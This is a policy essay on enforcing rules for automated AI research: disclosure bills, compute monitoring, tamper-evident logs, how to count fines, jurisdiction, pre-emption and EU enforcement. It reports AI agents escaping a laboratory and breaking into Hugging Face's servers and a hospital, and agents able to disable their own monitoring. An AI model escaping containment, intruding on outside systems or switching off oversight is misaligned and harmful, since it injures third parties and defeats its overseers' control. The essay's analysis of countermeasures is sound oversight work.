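The Whitesides bill would require a laboratory to tell the government, on request, how far it had used AI to develop a model, even if nothing had gone wrong. The laboratory would have to include an estimate of the work done "without human review". But the duty would apply only to laboratories that sign an agreement for government testing before release. CSIS lists five that have signed such agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Any of them could refuse to sign its next agreement if it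 found the questions too intrusive.

Computing power is harder to hide than a decision. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip manages in training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A supplier renting out that many chips would know about the run. But one round of 10^24 operations needs the same chips for only a day, and the supplier could easily mistake it for ordinary business. Reinforcement learning also resembles serving customers, because in both the model spends much of its time producing output. If a laboratory owns its data centre, a regulator has no independent supplier to ask.

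Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of training to check that the fingerprints matched the laboratory's records. This could expose a secret training run but would not show whether a person or an agent had decided to start it, so it would help enforce a limit on computing more than a limit on automation.

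### Who holds the logs?

After the July attack, Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did on its servers. OpenAI had nearly all the other evidence, including records of the agents' reasoning, the alerts and the staff's decisions. Tran argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that the complexity of AI systems puts claimants at a persistent disadvantage in gathering evidence.

American courts can order a company to hand over its records, and can penalise it for destroying them once it expects a lawsuit, but they can't order it to produce a log it never kept. A statute could therefore require companies to record every automated training run, including who or what started it, which models took part, whether the monitors were on, which alerts they raised and which outside systems the agents contacted.

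The cost of storage is a weak objection to requiring records of AI agents' decisions. If each record took two kilobytes, a billion decisions would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Full transcripts of the agents' reasoning would take more space, but storing them would still cost very little compared with training.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the logs would contain a laboratory's best research ideas. The laboratory could keep the logs itself and send the regulator only a daily hash, a short code computed from them. The regulator would learn nothing about the research, but a court could later check whether anyone had altered the logs, because altered logs would produce a different hash. A hash can't show that the logs were complete when it was computed. OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, so the logging would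 have to run on machines the agents cannot control.

Logs could also help identify the culprit. Hugging Face knew on 16 July when the attack had happened, and it probably had some network addresses. A regulator with the power to do so could have sent these details to every frontier laboratory and required each to search its records within a day. OpenAI might then have found its agents on 17 July instead of 20 July.

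Reversing the burden of proof would help most when logs are missing, because only the laboratory could have kept them. A general reversal would be unfair to a careful laboratory facing a weak claim, so the law could presume carelessness only when a required log is missing or altered. Liability gives laboratories a reason to keep few records, and this presumption would weaken it. The presumption could not help in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt, or in a civil case where the victim doesn't know whom to sue.

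### What counts as one violation?

Most existing fines are for missing documents or late reports, which are fairly easy to count. According to Skadden, violations of SB 315 include failing to publish a required document, get an audit or report an incident. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that missed disclosure deadlines can lead to daily penalties.

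Counting violations becomes much harder when a law regulates the loop itself. Suppose a law requires a monitor on every automated training loop and sets the same maximum fines as Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A laboratory runs a loop without a monitor for 30 days, and the loop completes 4,000 rounds a day.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum fine |
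|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million |
| Each day | 30 | $88 million |
| Each round of the loop | 120,000 | About $360 billion |

A frontier laboratory could easily pay the lowest figure, but the highest would bankrupt it. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a court would probably not impose $360 billion, though nobody can predict how much it would impose instead.

Courts sometimes count small violations one by one. In 2020 a California court fined Johnson & Johnson about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. The state had sued partly under the same unfair competition law that it is now using against OpenAI. The penalties in that case could be far larger if the court found that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards and counted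 each reader, instead of each escaped agent, as a violation. With a million readers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by specifying the unit. The best unit for a missing monitor is probably one day of one loop, since a laboratory can't reduce the count by merging its rounds or raise it by accident when the loop speeds up. A Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also counts by the day. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill's maximum penalty is $250,000 per violation, per day, which would be $7.5 million for the 30 days if the missing monitor were a single violation. The rule is clear, but the penalty is too small to matter much to a large laboratory.

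### Work and victims in other countries

A laboratory could move its training loops to a data centre in a country without such rules, but the hospital could still sue it for damages where it has its offices. Regulation would be easier to escape, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but the Supreme Court held in 2010 that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome that presumption. Congress should therefore state that the Act's duties apply to a company wherever its chips are.

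Renting computing power abroad is already common enough to complicate export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Nvidia has also said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

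Enforcing these rules against a foreign laboratory with no American office is much harder. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory in Shenzhen and breaks into a hospital in Texas. An American court generally needs some deliberate connection between the defendant and the place where the victim sues, and the laboratory could argue that it had never heard of the hospital. If the hospital won anyway, it would still have to collect the money, and China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing civil judgments, although Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones. Courts in many countries refuse to collect another state's fines. German courts also refuse to enforce American punitive damages, so Weil's $100 billion awards would be especially hard to collect abroad.

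These obstacles are smaller if the foreign laboratory has customers or bank accounts in the victim's country. A court can seize its assets there, and the government can threaten to exclude it from the market. Tran considers international compensation schemes modelled on those for nuclear accidents, with strict liability and pooled funds, but doubts that governments will agree on them while they treat AI as an arms race.

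These rules are hardest to enforce when a model's weights have been published, because no shutdown order can recall the downloaded copies and anyone with enough chips can run one in a self-improvement loop. The law can still punish whoever runs the loop, if the authorities find them, or hold the original laboratory liable, as the ARCH Act would. Before release, a government can require tests of how well the model can improve itself, but afterwards it has to rely mostly on monitoring large users of computing power.

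### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that American limits would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of Chinese companies, which no American court or agency controls. If that happened, the rules would have made the world less safe even by their supporters' standards. This is a serious argument against a unilateral ban or a strict speed limit, because a rule that halved the pace of American laboratories would lose them six months of progress a year.

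The concern about slowing American laboratories is a weak argument against most of the other rules. If monitors and logs slowed the laboratories by 5%, which seems high, they would lose about 18 days a year. Making a laboratory pay for its agents' break-ins would not slow a laboratory that prevents them. Better containment might even protect the American lead, since an agent that can escape a sandbox may also be able to take trade secrets with it.

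China's pace also depends partly on American chips, and the US government has not acted as if every week mattered. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Congress is now considering tighter restrictions.

An agreement with China would answer the objection more fully. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Each country would need to verify what the other was doing, so monitoring computing power would matter even more than it does at home.

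### Do politicians want enforcement?

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Trump told reporters the same day that technology executives would "be policing each other". Earlier that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued that Congress was less qualified than the laboratories to understand the technology. Like Weil's doubts about Congress, Johnson's argument is a better objection to rules on model design than to a duty to keep logs.

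The accord might still have some legal effect. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't get one may be deceiving its customers or investors, and consumer protection agencies can act on that. But the company would be liable for the deception, not for the missing audit.

The November elections have improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need the support of many Republicans, about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate. But restrictions on chip exports have support from both parties, and their sponsors hope to attach them to the yearly defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. AI safety rules could be attached to the bill too.

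Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, is revising it and may go ahead without him. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Whitesides has helped found a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Most of the binding American rules on frontier AI come from states, and federal law can override them (pre-emption). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State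 AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that neither the president nor the agency can override state laws. EPIC is probably right about the executive order, because a president can't cancel a state law by himself.

But political pressure can weaken or block AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. In Utah, the White House called a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

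A statute would be more effective than either. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave generally applicable law in place, so the hospital could still sue for negligence. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She had released only a summary of it by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

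The technology industry wants one national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker against frontier AI laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to very large companies. Illinois has also reduced duplication by letting officials designate equivalent federal rules under SB 315, so a laboratory that complies with those rules also satisfies the state's (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

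The timing of these rules may matter as much as their wording. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, there could be a period when neither applies. The bill gives large laboratories a year to publish their first safety framework, which is long enough for a fast training loop to produce many generations of models.

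### What enforcement has produced so far

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including inspection, took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, while Mills dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. These are an early step, and news coverage up to the start of December describes requests for information but no fines.

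The Commission has since asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents involving their agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports an official's explanation that the AI Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the courts accept this reading, Article 101 could apply to escaped research models after all. OpenAI could reply that a model's escape does not count as a sale, and some legal experts agree that the Act covers only models already on the market.

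There has been little time to enforce the new American frontier AI laws. New York's law has not taken effect yet, and California's main case against OpenAI relies on older laws rather than SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, so enforcement there will depend on that official's priorities and budget, and the hospital could not use the law to recover its $2 million.

The European Union's law on online platforms gives some idea of how long fines might take. The Commission has supervised the largest platforms under that law since April 2023. *Soziale Medien*, from the German newspaper site inSüdthüringen, counts 20 preliminary findings of a violation but only three companies fined, for a total of €870 million. The first fine, against X, came in December 2025, about two years and eight months after supervision began. At that pace, the first fine for a general-purpose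 AI model would come in the spring of 2029. The Commission argues that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better behaviour more than fines. It recently closed one case after Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. It could accept similar commitments from an AI laboratory long before it was ready to impose a fine.
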